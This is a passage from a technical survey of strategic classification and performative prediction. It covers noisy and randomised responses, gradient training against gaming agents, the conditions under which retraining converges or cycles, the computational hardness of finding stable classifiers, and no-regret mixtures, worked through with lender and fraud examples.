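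The number of changes in step 1 is finite but can be very large. With h = 0.1 and k = 0.01, even a tightened version of the bound allows the expected value of the monopolist's good to change by up to 90,000 per unit of price (own calculation). This limit is proportional to 1/(h²k), so shrinking the noise and the cut-off lets the sender use more complicated patterns, although it also makes the receiver's records more accurate.

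The restriction on strategies excludes even some with bounded densities. If the sender drops the factor p from the example above, its densities stay bounded but no longer fade out near zero. Cho and Libgober exclude this strategy because its densities aren't continuous there. Yet they also remark in their appendix that the algorithm converges without any restriction on the sender's strategies. Both statements can hold if "converges" refers only to step 1. A receiver can learn the best response to the blurred version of any strategy, but step 2 needs continuity to show that this response is also good against the strategy itself.

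ε-rationality is also weaker than it looks. A buyer who refuses to pay 19.9 for a good worth 20 gives up only 0.1, so for ε = 0.1 the refusal counts as rational. In the example with cells, such refusals raised the monopolist's profit by 1.15 per buyer per period. Cho and Libgober state that smoothing has a negligible effect on the sender's surplus, but the three steps bound only the receiver's loss.

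### Agents who aim imprecisely

So far, applicants have moved exactly to the lender's cut-off or not at all. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt prove that rational agents with full information always behave this way. Unless nobody moves, scores pile up at the boundary and leave an empty stretch below it. Differences in cost between agents change who moves but not where they go. Agents who only roughly maximise their payoff may overshoot the boundary, but they never stop short of it, so the gap remains.

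Real data often show no bunching at a cut-off. In a set of FICO credit scores from 2003, the distribution ran smoothly through 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. This is weak evidence, since lenders use various cut-offs and also look at other features. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews, but an earlier study found no significant jump at the rounding points. The distribution of scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the cut-off while teachers could alter scores directly, and the jump disappeared after a grading reform. Bunching is probably most common where people can control the score precisely.

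Jumps also make equilibrium fragile. With one honest applicant in a hundred, the retraining lender's cut-off kept cycling between 0.5 and just under 0.6. If half of the applicants are honest, it climbs only to 0.567 (own calculation). The swings are therefore widest when almost all applicants game, as the standard model assumes.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model in which each agent responds perfectly to a slightly wrong classifier. If the real parameters are θ, the agent responds to θ + ξ, where ξ is a normally distributed error with mean zero. They add this noise to obtain "aggregate smoothness". Let DPR(θ, θ′) be the error of classifier θ′ on the data that θ produces. Aggregate smoothness requires that the derivative of DPR with respect to θ′ exists and is continuous in both θ and θ′.

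Any agent model with this property has a locally stable classifier, meaning a local minimum, or at least a stationary point, of the error on the data that agents produce in response to it. Adding honest agents preserves the property, as long as the error on unaltered data also changes smoothly with the classifier. The noisy-response model has the property when the classifier is a cut-off on one feature.

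Suppose the lender's applicants misjudge the cut-off by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and go to where they think it is if they can reach it (own calculation):

| Applicants | Best cut-off if the lender commits | Error there | Where retraining can rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respond exactly | 0.7 | 0% | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 1% never game, the rest respond exactly | 0.7 | 0.2% | Nowhere |
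| All misjudge the cut-off | 0.5 | 8.0% | 0.569 |
| 1% never game, the rest misjudge the cut-off | 0.5 | 7.9% | 0.568 |

The noise restores a resting point, and a few honest applicants barely shift it. The noise also reverses the advice to a lender who commits to a cut-off. Half of those who move now stop short, so a cut-off of 0.7 rejects 60 per cent of the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.7, and its error is 12 per cent. A cut-off of 0.5 has a lower error and doesn't require qualified applicants to move. This agrees with a more general result by Jagadeesan and colleagues for cut-offs on one feature. They compare models in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and are never worse off under a lower cut-off. Among these models, under mild assumptions, the one with exactly rational agents has the highest optimal cut-off and so the highest social burden.

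The designer now has to know how large people's errors are. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating this from experiments with individuals before deploying any classifier. The model also assumes that errors are centred on the truth, so it doesn't cover a population that consistently underestimates a hidden cut-off. Even if a stable classifier exists, retraining may never reach it, although the noise damped the oscillations in their simulations with 100,000 agents.

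### Accepting people with some probability

A receiver can also make the response gradual by randomising its own decision. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a small example. Half of the agents have feature 1 and are unqualified, and the other half have feature 2 and are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an agent's payoff, and moving from feature 1 to feature 2 subtracts 0.5. Every deterministic rule is right at most half the time, because if the receiver accepts only feature 2, everyone moves there. If the receiver instead always accepts feature 2 and accepts feature 1 with probability 0.5, the expected gain from moving equals the loss, so nobody moves and the accuracy is 75 per cent.

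Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the costs that qualified agents incur by moving to new features. They prove that at least one of the most efficient rules gives no agent a reason to move, provided that moving to a less qualified feature is free and a direct move never costs more than a detour. The proof takes any rule f and sets each agent's new probability of acceptance to the maximum over y of f(y) − cost(x, y), which is the agent's highest possible net payoff under f. This new probability rises no faster than the cost of moving, so no agent gains by moving. Unqualified agents are accepted no more often than before, and qualified agents lose no more in probability than they save in costs. The theorem fails if efficiency is redefined to give costs less weight than accuracy.

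In the lender example, an applicant would raise their score by up to 0.2 to be accepted, so the probability of acceptance can rise by at most 5 percentage points for each 0.01 of score. The best such rule starts accepting applicants at 0.4 and accepts everyone from 0.6. Its error is 5 per cent and no applicant incurs a cost, so its efficiency is 0.95. The cut-off of 0.7 makes no errors, but qualified applicants' costs come to 0.1 per person in the population, so its efficiency is 0.9 (own calculation). A lender who cares only about accuracy would still choose 0.7.

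Randomising works only if the lender is bound to it. Once everyone has left their score unchanged, the lender can see who is qualified and would rather accept everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best deterministic one gives the receiver a similar incentive to abandon it. A receiver is willing to randomise only at features where accepting and rejecting are equally accurate, and it could reject everyone with those features without losing accuracy.

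There are other obstacles. The law may require a lender to treat identical applicants the same way, and applicants get several draws when there are several lenders. An unqualified applicant with a score of 0.45 has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance from one lender, but a 76 per cent chance of at least one acceptance from five (own calculation).

Noisier features can have the same effect without tempting the receiver to change its rule. In the small example, suppose the receiver sees a 2 for every qualified agent, and a 1 or a 2 with equal probability for an unqualified agent who hasn't paid to look qualified. Accepting every 2 is right 75 per cent of the time, and no agent gains by paying to look qualified. The receiver has no reason to change its rule, because it can't tell which agents with a 2 are qualified. Braverman and Garg argue that it is easier to limit what information an institution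 gets than to make it ignore information it has.

They also consider two groups with the same qualifications, one of which finds it somewhat harder to raise a score. Without noise, the most accurate single cut-off serves the larger group better, whichever group that is. With enough noise, nobody in either group changes their score, and accuracy is the same for both. In one example with groups of equal size, noise also slightly improves overall accuracy. With noise, the receiver keeps 91 per cent of the advantage over guessing that it would have without gaming, compared with 88 per cent without noise. The example requires scores to be only weakly related to qualification. If the advantage without gaming is 4 percentage points, noise adds about a tenth of a point (own calculation).

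*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of features. The receiver publishes a probability distribution over classifiers and draws one for each agent. The best distribution is never less accurate than the best single classifier, because it can put all its weight on that one. By Theorem 1, the best distribution is strictly more accurate if the best single classifier makes some errors and there are two equally good ones with no best response in common. For example, one classifier might rely on income and the other on savings, and faking both is harder than faking one.

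These conditions are not sufficient. The proof assumes that a response aimed at one classifier harms that classifier more than any other response would, which can fail when qualified agents need to move to be accepted. Suppose the lender sees two copies of each applicant's score, applicants must pay to raise each copy separately, and 1 per cent of applicants, chosen at random, have the wrong label. A cut-off of 0.7 on either copy has an error of 1 per cent, and no rule, randomised or not, can do better. Tossing a coin to choose which copy to use raises the error to nearly 11 per cent, because qualified applicants below 0.6 no longer find it worth moving (own calculation). Randomising can help, as Braverman and Garg's example shows, but a designer has to check each case.

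Geary and Gouk also study how much data a randomised rule needs. They consider the rule that does best on n training examples after agents have responded, and bound how much its error exceeds the lowest possible error. With probability 1 − δ, the excess is at most 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where R is the Rademacher complexity of the deterministic classifiers, a measure of how well they can fit random labels. The bound shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary learning. For single cut-offs and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 10 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.2 points with a million (own calculation).

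However, one step of the proof is unsound. It takes the largest gap between true and measured error, averaged over training samples, and replaces it with the largest average gap. The average gap is zero for any fixed rule and response, so this step would make the largest gap zero on average too. The rate is still plausible, since Sundaram and colleagues have a similar bound for deterministic classifiers, but it needs a different proof. These results all cover a single round, and randomised online algorithms need a separate analysis.

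### Training through the response

Jumps in the response cause trouble during training as well. Most modern classifiers learn by gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in the parameters changes the loss. An agent who either leaps to the boundary or stays put gives little useful information about this. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, therefore replace the hard decision in the agent's payoff with a smooth curve,

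u(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1),

where z is the classifier's score for the agent. The curve runs from −1 to 1 and approaches the hard decision as the "temperature" τ falls. It is the difference of two convex functions, so a standard procedure can find the agent's response by solving a series of easier problems. The training algorithm then differentiates this response with respect to the classifier's parameters. The deployed classifier still makes hard decisions. At a high temperature, though, an agent gains by getting closer to the boundary without crossing it, so the classifier trains against agents who are not quite the rational ones.

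On the spam data that Hardt and colleagues used, an ordinary linear classifier was right 81 per cent of the time without gaming and 54 per cent with it. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69 per cent at best, and Levanon and Rosenfeld's method reached about 80 per cent over most of the range of costs tested. The gap mostly reflects the newer method's flexibility, since it trained with the correct cost function and the older algorithm can handle only a simpler kind of cost. Levanon and Rosenfeld simulated the gaming with their own formula, at a temperature of 0.2 instead of the 1 they used in training.

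The method depends on a good model of the agents' response. In an artificial test, agents could move only along a curve. A classifier trained as if they could move freely was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for one trained without accounting for gaming. A version that first learned the shape of the curve from data reached 98 per cent. In another artificial test, the designer had only a rough estimate of the agents' costs. Training against the estimate gave 74 per cent accuracy, and training against the worst cost in a range around it gave 91 per cent.

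The costs must be convex, and the score must be linear in the features that agents can change, though it can depend on other features in any way. For example, Levanon and Rosenfeld trained a recurrent neural network to predict bankruptcy from a company's financial history, where the company could alter only the latest figures. This network was about 15 percentage points more accurate than one trained without accounting for gaming.

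Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, drop the requirement of linearity. An earlier shortcut has each agent maximise the classifier's raw score minus the cost. Some agents then go further past the boundary than they need to, and others stay put although they could afford to cross. Geary and colleagues look instead for the cheapest point x′ with a score z(x′) of at least ε, a small positive number, and a cost below 2. They combine these conditions in one function:

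L = cost(x, x′) − λ(z(x′) − ε) + μ(cost(x, x′) − 2).

The algorithm adjusts x′ to lower L and adjusts the multipliers λ and μ, which can't be negative, to raise it. The longer x′ violates a condition, the more heavily L penalises the violation. If the search finds no way across the boundary within the agent's budget, the agent stays at x. In a test with a linear classifier, this method reproduced the exact best responses. With a curved boundary, the search may miss the best response.

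They tested the method on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting borrowers' financial distress. A small neural network trained in the ordinary way was right 73.6 per cent of the time without gaming and 50.0 per cent with it. Training against the new responses raised accuracy under gaming to 54.3 per cent but lowered accuracy without gaming to 62.5 per cent. The network trained against the responses is therefore more accurate overall only when more than about 72 per cent of borrowers game (own calculation).

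The more thorough search also matters for testing. On the second network, it found that 70 per cent of borrowers could alter their features successfully, while the earlier shortcut found only 44 per cent. A designer who tested that network with the shortcut would have estimated its accuracy under gaming at 62.6 per cent, more than 8 points too high.

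## Retraining: when it settles, when it cycles and what regularisation buys

Training against simulated responses requires a model of how agents react. A receiver without one can still deploy a classifier, collect the resulting data, refit and repeat. Whether this process settles depends on how much the data change in response to the classifier, which loss the receiver minimises and how much old data it keeps.

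### Stable and optimal classifiers

Let D(θ) be the data distribution that results when the receiver deploys a classifier with parameters θ, and let DPR(θ, θ′) again be the average loss of a classifier θ′ on D(θ). Then θ is performatively stable if, with θ held fixed, θ′ = θ minimises DPR(θ, θ′), and performatively optimal if it minimises DPR(θ, θ).

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* matches stable classifiers to Nash equilibria and optimal ones to Stackelberg equilibria with the receiver as leader.

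An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the stable and optimal values can differ. An event has probability ½ + p in one group and ½ − p in another. The receiver forecasts ½ + θ and ½ − θ, and these forecasts are partly self-fulfilling. Suppose p = 0.2 + 0.2θ (own calculation from the paper's formulas). Refitting sets θ equal to p, so the stable value of θ is 0.25. The optimal value is 0.333, although p is then only 0.267. This forecast exaggerates the difference between the groups, but doing so makes the event easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. If the receiver deployed 0.333 and then refitted, θ would move back towards 0.25.

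Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is easier to check than optimality. The receiver can check stability by refitting on the data it already has and seeing whether the classifier changes. To check optimality, it would have to know how well every other classifier would perform on the data that its own deployment would produce.

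### When refitting brings classifiers closer together

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which retraining always settles. It uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity s limits how far the data move. If the parameters change by one unit, turning the old distribution into the new one means moving the data points by at most s on average. (This is the earth mover's distance.)
- The smoothness b limits how fast the gradient of the loss, taken with respect to the parameters, changes when a data point moves by one unit.
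- The strong convexity c is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards. At a distance d from the minimum, the gradient is at least cd.

Let G(θ) be the classifier that the receiver gets by refitting on D(θ), and compare two deployed classifiers, θ₁ and θ₂. On the data from θ₂, the average gradient at G(θ₂) is zero, because G(θ₂) is the best fit there. Now replace those data with the data from θ₁. The points move by at most s‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ on average, so the gradient at G(θ₂) changes by at most sb‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. But G(θ₁) is the best fit to the new data, so strong convexity makes the gradient at G(θ₂) at least c‖G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)‖. Together these give

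‖G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)‖ ≤ r‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, where r = sb/c.

This version of the proof assumes that the best fits don't lie on the edge of the allowed set; the published proof also covers fits that do. If r is below 1, refitting brings any two classifiers closer together. There is then exactly one stable classifier, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most r. Cutting that distance to 1 per cent of its initial value takes at most 21 rounds if r = 0.8, but up to 459 if r = 0.99 (own calculation).

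Perdomo and colleagues define smoothness so that b also limits how fast the gradient changes with the parameters, but their argument uses only the limit on how fast it changes with the data. Farina and Perdomo state the condition in this narrower form in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). The difference matters once the receiver adds a penalty.

Every one of the assumptions is needed. For example, suppose the receiver picks a number x between −1 and 1, its loss is xz, and every data point z equals sx for some positive s. This loss is convex but has no curvature. If x is positive, so are the data, and the best fit is −1. The data then turn negative, and the best fit is 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 for ever, however small s is.

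Retraining may still settle when r ≥ 1, because s, b and c describe worst cases. Perdomo and colleagues simulated 18,357 loan applicants from the Give Me Some Credit data, who altered three of their ten features in proportion to the classifier's weights. Full refits settled within a few rounds when the sensitivity was small and diverged when it was large. The researchers also tried a slower method that takes one gradient step per round. It too converged at the smaller sensitivities, even though every sensitivity they tested exceeded the limit in the corresponding theorem.

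With finite samples, the original guarantee is much weaker. It requires r below ½, and the number of samples per round grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the target distance to the stable classifier takes about two thousand times as much data (own calculation).

The lender who retrains its cut-off fails the test because its loss, a count of errors, is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The lender can therefore have a range of resting points, or none. Its applicants aren't especially sensitive, since raising the cut-off by 0.01 moves scores by at most 0.004 on average, which makes s 0.4 (own calculation).

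### Settling on a bad classifier

Even when retraining settles, the resulting classifier may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable classifier lies within 2Ls/c of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. This guarantees that stable classifiers are close to optimal ones if the data barely react, but otherwise the bound may be too loose to be useful.

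*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable classifier can be the worst one available. Suppose x again lies between −1 and 1, the loss is ½x² − xz, and the data z land at 0.8x (own calculation). Here b = c = 1, so r = 0.8. Each refit sets x to 0.8 times its old value, so retraining converges to 0. But when we include the data's response to x, the loss is ½x² − 0.8x² = −0.3x², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. The bound of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't help, since it allows the stable point and the optimum to be 1.6 apart in a range only 2 wide. In problems of this form, retraining leads to the maximum loss whenever r is between ½ and 1. A receiver therefore can't judge how good its classifier is from the fact that retraining has settled.

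### A response that overshoots

Suppose a receiver publishes a forecast x of fraud, on an arbitrary scale, and inspects more cases when the forecast is high (own calculation throughout this example). Senders then attempt less fraud, and the data become z = 1 − 1.2x. If the loss is ½(x − z)², then b = c = 1 and s = 1.2, so r = 1.2. The only stable forecast is 1/2.2, or about 0.455, which is also optimal because its error is zero.

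Retraining moves the forecast away from 0.455. Starting at 0.5, the forecast goes to 0.4, 0.52, 0.376 and 0.549. Each refit lands on the other side of 0.455, 1.2 times as far away as before. If the forecast has to stay between 0 and 1, it reaches 0 after 13 refits and then alternates between 0 and 1.

Adding a quadratic penalty of weight 0.5 makes the receiver minimise ½(x − z)² + ¼x². This raises c to 1.5 but leaves b at 1, because the penalty doesn't involve the data, so r falls to 0.8. (If b also had to limit how fast the gradient changes with x, it would rise to 1.5 as well, and r would seem to stay at 1.2.) Each refit now gives (1 − 1.2x)/1.5, and retraining converges to 0.370. The data there are at 0.556, so the receiver permanently underestimates fraud by 0.185.

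Any weight above 0.2 brings r below 1. A weight of 0.25 moves the resting point only to 0.408, but r is then 0.96, and it takes 113 rounds instead of 21 to cut the distance from the resting point to 1 per cent of its initial value. The designer therefore has to choose between a larger lasting error and slower convergence.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives this for squared loss in general. Suppose the average outcome is a fixed signal plus β times the prediction. With a penalty of weight δ, each refit multiplies the distance to the resting point by β/(1 + δ). The resting point is the signal divided by 1 + δ − β, or by 1 − β without the penalty. The penalty serves only to restrain the feedback, because this setting has none of the noise that textbooks usually recommend such penalties to guard against.

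Hardt also shows how to undo the bias. Three consecutive forecasts are enough to work out β. With a penalty of 0.5 and a start at 0.5, the forecasts are 0.5, 0.267 and 0.453. The changes are −0.233 and 0.187, whose ratio is −0.8, and multiplying by 1.5 gives β = −1.2. The signal is then 1, and the unpenalised stable point is 1/2.2, or about 0.455. This works even if retraining is diverging, so the receiver could skip the penalty, deploy three times and then deploy 0.455. The method requires a linear response that stays the same from round to round. When β is close to 1, dividing by 1 − β also turns small measurement errors into large ones.

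Other remedies avoid the bias without having to estimate β. The receiver can move only part of the way to each refit, or include older data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, and they also observed faster convergence on benchmarks. In the fraud example, the methods compare as follows:

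| Method | Distance to resting point | Settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on the latest data | Grows by a factor of 1.2 a round | Nowhere |
| Same, with a penalty of 0.5 | Shrinks by a factor of 0.8 | 0.370 |
| Move halfway to each refit | Shrinks by a factor of 0.1 | 0.455 |
| Refit on the last two rounds equally | Shrinks by a factor of 0.77 on average | 0.455 |
| Refit on all past data | Shrinks like t^(−2.2) after t rounds | 0.455 |

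The comparison changes when forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a forecast of x makes the data land at 1 + 1.2x. Moving halfway and reusing old data now only slow the divergence, because every refit moves the forecast away from the only stable one, −5. The penalty of 0.5 does make retraining settle, but at 3.33, which has the opposite sign from the stable forecast.

### When a penalty removes the equilibrium that matters

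*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that a penalty strong enough to force r below 1 may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. The paper gives no example, but one is easy to build. Suppose a platform forecasts an item's popularity on a scale from −1 to 1, and a forecast of x makes the actual popularity 1.5x, capped at −1 and 1 (own calculation). The stable forecasts are −1, 0 and 1. Retraining from any positive forecast ends at 1, and from any negative one at −1, so it settles even though r is 1.5.

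A cautious designer who wants r below 1 needs a penalty above 0.5. With a penalty of 0.6, r is 0.94 and the only resting point is 0. The penalty has removed both outcomes at which the forecast was informative and correct, and kept the one that unpenalised retraining moves away from. A designer should therefore check whether retraining is unstable before adding a penalty to satisfy a sufficient condition.

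### A response that jumps

If the data jump when the classifier crosses a threshold, s is infinite, so no penalty argument based on r works. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example. The receiver picks x between 0 and 1 with squared loss (x − z)², where z is 1 if x is below ½ and 0 otherwise. In the fraud case, a forecast x of ½ or more triggers a full inspection, and nobody tries to get fraud past it.

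If the receiver deploys 1, it receives only zeros and refits to 0. It then receives only ones and refits to 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no number is stable. There is still an optimal number, since the loss is lowest at ½, where it is ¼.

Jumps like this also occur in practice. Public schools in Wisconsin gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating was below a cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues found that students just below the cut-off were markedly more likely to graduate than those just above it.

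### Why a stable classifier can be hard to find

A stable classifier exists for any r if the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the parameters lie in a bounded set. With a single parameter, the receiver can find one by bisection. It deploys a value, refits, keeps the upper half of the range if the refit is higher or the lower half if it is lower, and repeats. With many parameters, the receiver can no longer work out from a refit which part of the range to discard.

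*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding an approximately stable classifier is PPAD-complete when r is just above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is certain to exist but may be very hard to find. One example is finding the end of a road in a huge network of one-way roads, where every junction has at most one road in and one road out. Someone who starts where a road begins knows that it must end somewhere, but the number of junctions along the way may be exponential in the size of the problem's description. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is also PPAD-complete, so a fast method for finding stable classifiers would also give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, which few researchers expect to exist.

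The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a linear response. The hard cases begin at a value of r above 1 that depends on the accuracy ε the receiver wants. They appear by r = 1 + ε/0.0147, which is 1.07 for an accuracy of 0.001 (own calculation). Efficient algorithms exist when r is closer to 1. The paper also proves, without relying on any conjecture about complexity classes, that a method that learns about the response only by refitting may need a number of refits exponential in the number of parameters.

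These hard cases use responses that might not arise in any population of applicants. It is still an open question how hard it is to find a stable classifier in the standard model of Hardt and colleagues, and the paper suggests that the problem may be easier there. The paper proves PPAD-hardness only for a version in which the receiver also sets the costs of gaming, for instance through audits and sanctions.

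The outlook is worse for optimal classifiers in the standard model. Finding one was already known to be NP-hard, and a natural fallback is local search, which changes the decision for one kind of applicant at a time as long as this reduces the error. The same paper proves that finding a classifier that no single change improves is PLS-hard, where PLS is the class of problems that ask for such a local optimum. A local optimum always exists, since the error can't keep falling for ever, but local search may take exponentially many steps to reach one, and no known method is fast on every problem in PLS.

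The proof encodes the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any one node to the other group wouldn't increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Accepting a type of applicant corresponds to moving a node. The construction lets the receiver choose any list of decisions, so it doesn't apply to a lender that chooses a single cut-off, because that lender can try every cut-off.

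### Mixtures of past classifiers

A stable classifier may not exist, and one that does may be computationally hard to find. A receiver can avoid both problems by randomising over classifiers. A mixture of classifiers is stable if no fixed classifier would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that ordinary online learning produces such mixtures, however the sender responds.

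The receiver runs a no-regret learner for T rounds, then picks one of the T resulting classifiers uniformly at random. A no-regret learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed classifier on the same data by an amount, Regret(T), that grows more slowly than T, even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing that round's classifier. The random mixture is stable to within Regret(T)/T, on average over the data the receiver draws.

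The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed classifier θ*. In round t, the learner deploys θ_t and receives one observation z_t from D(θ_t). Over all rounds, the learner's total loss on these observations exceeds that of θ* by at most Regret(T). Stability concerns expected losses, which differ from the observed ones by sampling noise. Because the learner chose θ_t before z_t arrived, the noise in each round has mean zero given the earlier rounds, so its sum also has mean zero. The proof assumes nothing about how D(θ) depends on θ, so it holds even if the response jumps or overshoots.

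In the cycle example, suppose the receiver starts at 1 and then always deploys the average of all past data, which is the best fit to them. Its forecasts are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on (own calculation). After the first round, the forecast in round t is ½ if t is odd and ½ − 1/(2(t − 1)) if t is even. A new observation can move an average of many only slightly, so the forecast crosses the threshold by less and less. A receiver that refits on the latest round alone makes the full jump every time, because it ignores the previous round's data, which were on the other side.

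After 100 rounds, the receiver that keeps all its data has an average loss of 0.275. The best fixed number, ½, would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same data, so the mixture is stable to within 0.025, inside the theorem's bound of 0.056. In the 1, 0, 1, 0 cycle, the average loss is 1, while ½ would have had 0.25 on the same data, and this gap of 0.75 remains however long the cycle runs.

The speed depends on the loss. If its gradient is at most 1, the allowed set has a diameter of 1 and the loss is convex, online gradient descent gives a mixture that is stable to within 1.5/√T after T rounds. If c is also at least 1, both gradient descent and refitting on all past data tighten this to (1 + ln T)/(2T). An accuracy of 0.01 takes 22,500 rounds in the convex case and 342 in the strongly convex case (own calculation). Squared and logistic loss are not strongly convex unless the receiver adds a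 penalty, but the online Newton step still gives a rate of order d ln T/T for d parameters. These bounds are for the average over possible runs. The bound that holds with high probability for a single run shrinks only like 1/√T, and it is not known whether that can be improved.

Even a few hundred rounds may be too many for a firm that releases a new model once a month. Farina and Perdomo's paper on minimal deployments reduces the number to the order of d log(1/ε), up to smaller factors. After each deployment, their algorithm uses the average gradient on the new data to split the remaining parameter values in two, and discards the half where the gradient indicates a higher loss. When the remaining region is small, it computes weights for a mixture of the classifiers it has already deployed. In the cycle example, this amounts to bisection, with deployments at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, reaching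 0.499 on the tenth. An equal mixture of 0.5 and 0.499 is stable to within 0.0005 (own calculation). Farina and Perdomo also prove that no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer deployments when ε is below 1/d.

The same paper shows that if r is at most 1 and each deployment provides enough data, the receiver can average the parameters of the mixture that the algorithm finds to get a single stable classifier with the same accuracy. This works even at r = 1, where plain retraining can alternate for ever, and it doesn't slow down as r approaches 1.

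### What a stable mixture leaves open

A stable mixture need not identify a single stable classifier. In the cycle example, the forecasts gather around ½, but the data keep jumping between 0 and 1. If the receiver fixed its forecast at ½, all the data would land at 0, and refitting would move the forecast away from ½.

Stability also doesn't guarantee a low error. The definition compares the mixture with fixed classifiers on the data that the mixture produced, so stability amounts to having no external regret. Stackelberg regret instead compares the mixture with what another classifier would have achieved on the data that classifier would have produced. In the example from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, the worst available number is stable, and so is the mixture that always picks it. The lender's cut-off of 0.6 is stable with an error of 10 per cent, although a cut-off of 0.7 makes no errors.

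The theorem assumes that applicants respond to the classifier the receiver has drawn. If they know only the probabilities and have to act before the draw, they respond to the whole distribution of classifiers, and their data may look quite different. A receiver that wants the guarantee should draw a classifier and announce it before applicants act, for instance once a month.

The loss also has to be convex. Farina and Perdomo show that for some non-convex losses every mixture has a gap of at least ¼. For example, suppose the loss is 1 − (x − z)², where the receiver chooses x between 0 and 1 and wants to be far from the data z, but z always equals x. Whatever the mixture, switching to one of the endpoints, 0 or 1, would have reduced the expected loss by at least ¼ (own calculation). Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to them. A receiver that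 counts errors can avoid the problem by learning probabilities for a finite list of classifiers, because the expected number of errors is linear in those probabilities. The data must then be a response to the probabilities themselves.

### Populations that react slowly, and several receivers

So far the data have reacted in full before each refit. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) study "stateful" responses, in which the data also depend on earlier classifiers. In their model, a share a of the distribution adjusts to the current classifier in each round, and the rest stays as it was:

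D_t = (1 − a)D_{t−1} + aD(θ_t).

In the fraud example with data at 1 − 1.2x, retraining is steadier when people react slowly. If a share a of the population adjusts in each round, refitting on the latest data multiplies the distance to 0.455 by 1 − 2.2a. Retraining therefore converges whenever a is below 0.91, and when half of the population adjusts, the distance shrinks tenfold per round (own calculation). In that case, however, a receiver that measures the sensitivity after one round would find 0.6 instead of 1.2. If people later reacted faster, retraining that had looked safe could begin to diverge.

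Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to data that depend arbitrarily on the whole history. A no-regret learner's sequence of classifiers then has an average loss within Regret(T)/T of that of the best fixed classifier on the same data. The same proof works because it only requires that each classifier be chosen before its data arrive. But there may be no fixed distribution on which the mixture can be stable, so the guarantee is weaker than before and covers only the rounds that have already happened.

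Several lenders may also share one pool of applicants, so that each lender's data depend on everyone's classifiers. Earlier convergence results required the square root of the sum of the lenders' squared r values to be below 1. Three lenders with r = 0.5 each satisfy this, but four don't (own calculation). Farina and Perdomo's extension holds for any number of lenders and any strength of response. If every lender runs a no-regret learner, the mixture over rounds is stable for all of them. Because this is a mixture of joint choices, reproducing it would require all the lenders to go back to the classifiers they used in the same randomly chosen round. Competitors are unlikely to coordinate in this way, so the result is more useful for describing their shared history than for guiding any one lender's choice of classifier.

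### Signals that outlast the feedback

Hardt studies retraining when the classifier's own influence dominates. In the model with a fixed signal and feedback of strength β, plain retraining diverges when β is large and positive. But a receiver that only needs a ranking can rescale its predictions to the same overall size after every refit. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions then converge to the direction of the signal, however strong the positive feedback. Convergence slows as the feedback grows. If a video's watch time depends 10 per cent on its quality and 90 per cent on how prominently the platform displays it, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal shrinks by at least 10 per cent a round and falls to 1 per cent of its initial value within 44 rounds (own calculation).

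Keeping old data can slow convergence under this kind of feedback. Hardt analyses language models that developers retrain on a mixture of real text and the models' own output. If a tenth of each round's data is real and the developers discard data from earlier rounds, the distance to the real distribution shrinks by 10 per cent a round. If they keep everything and a tenth of each round's new data is real, the distance after t rounds shrinks only as t^(−0.1), so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it (own calculation). Keeping all past data reduces overshooting, but it preserves early mistakes when predictions are self-fulfilling.

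The ranking is also less reliable than the main theorem suggests if feedback differs between items. Suppose one video has quality 1 and no feedback, and another has quality 0.8 and feedback 0.5. Without rescaling, retraining settles at 1 for the better video and at 0.8/(1 − 0.5) = 1.6 for the worse one (own calculation).

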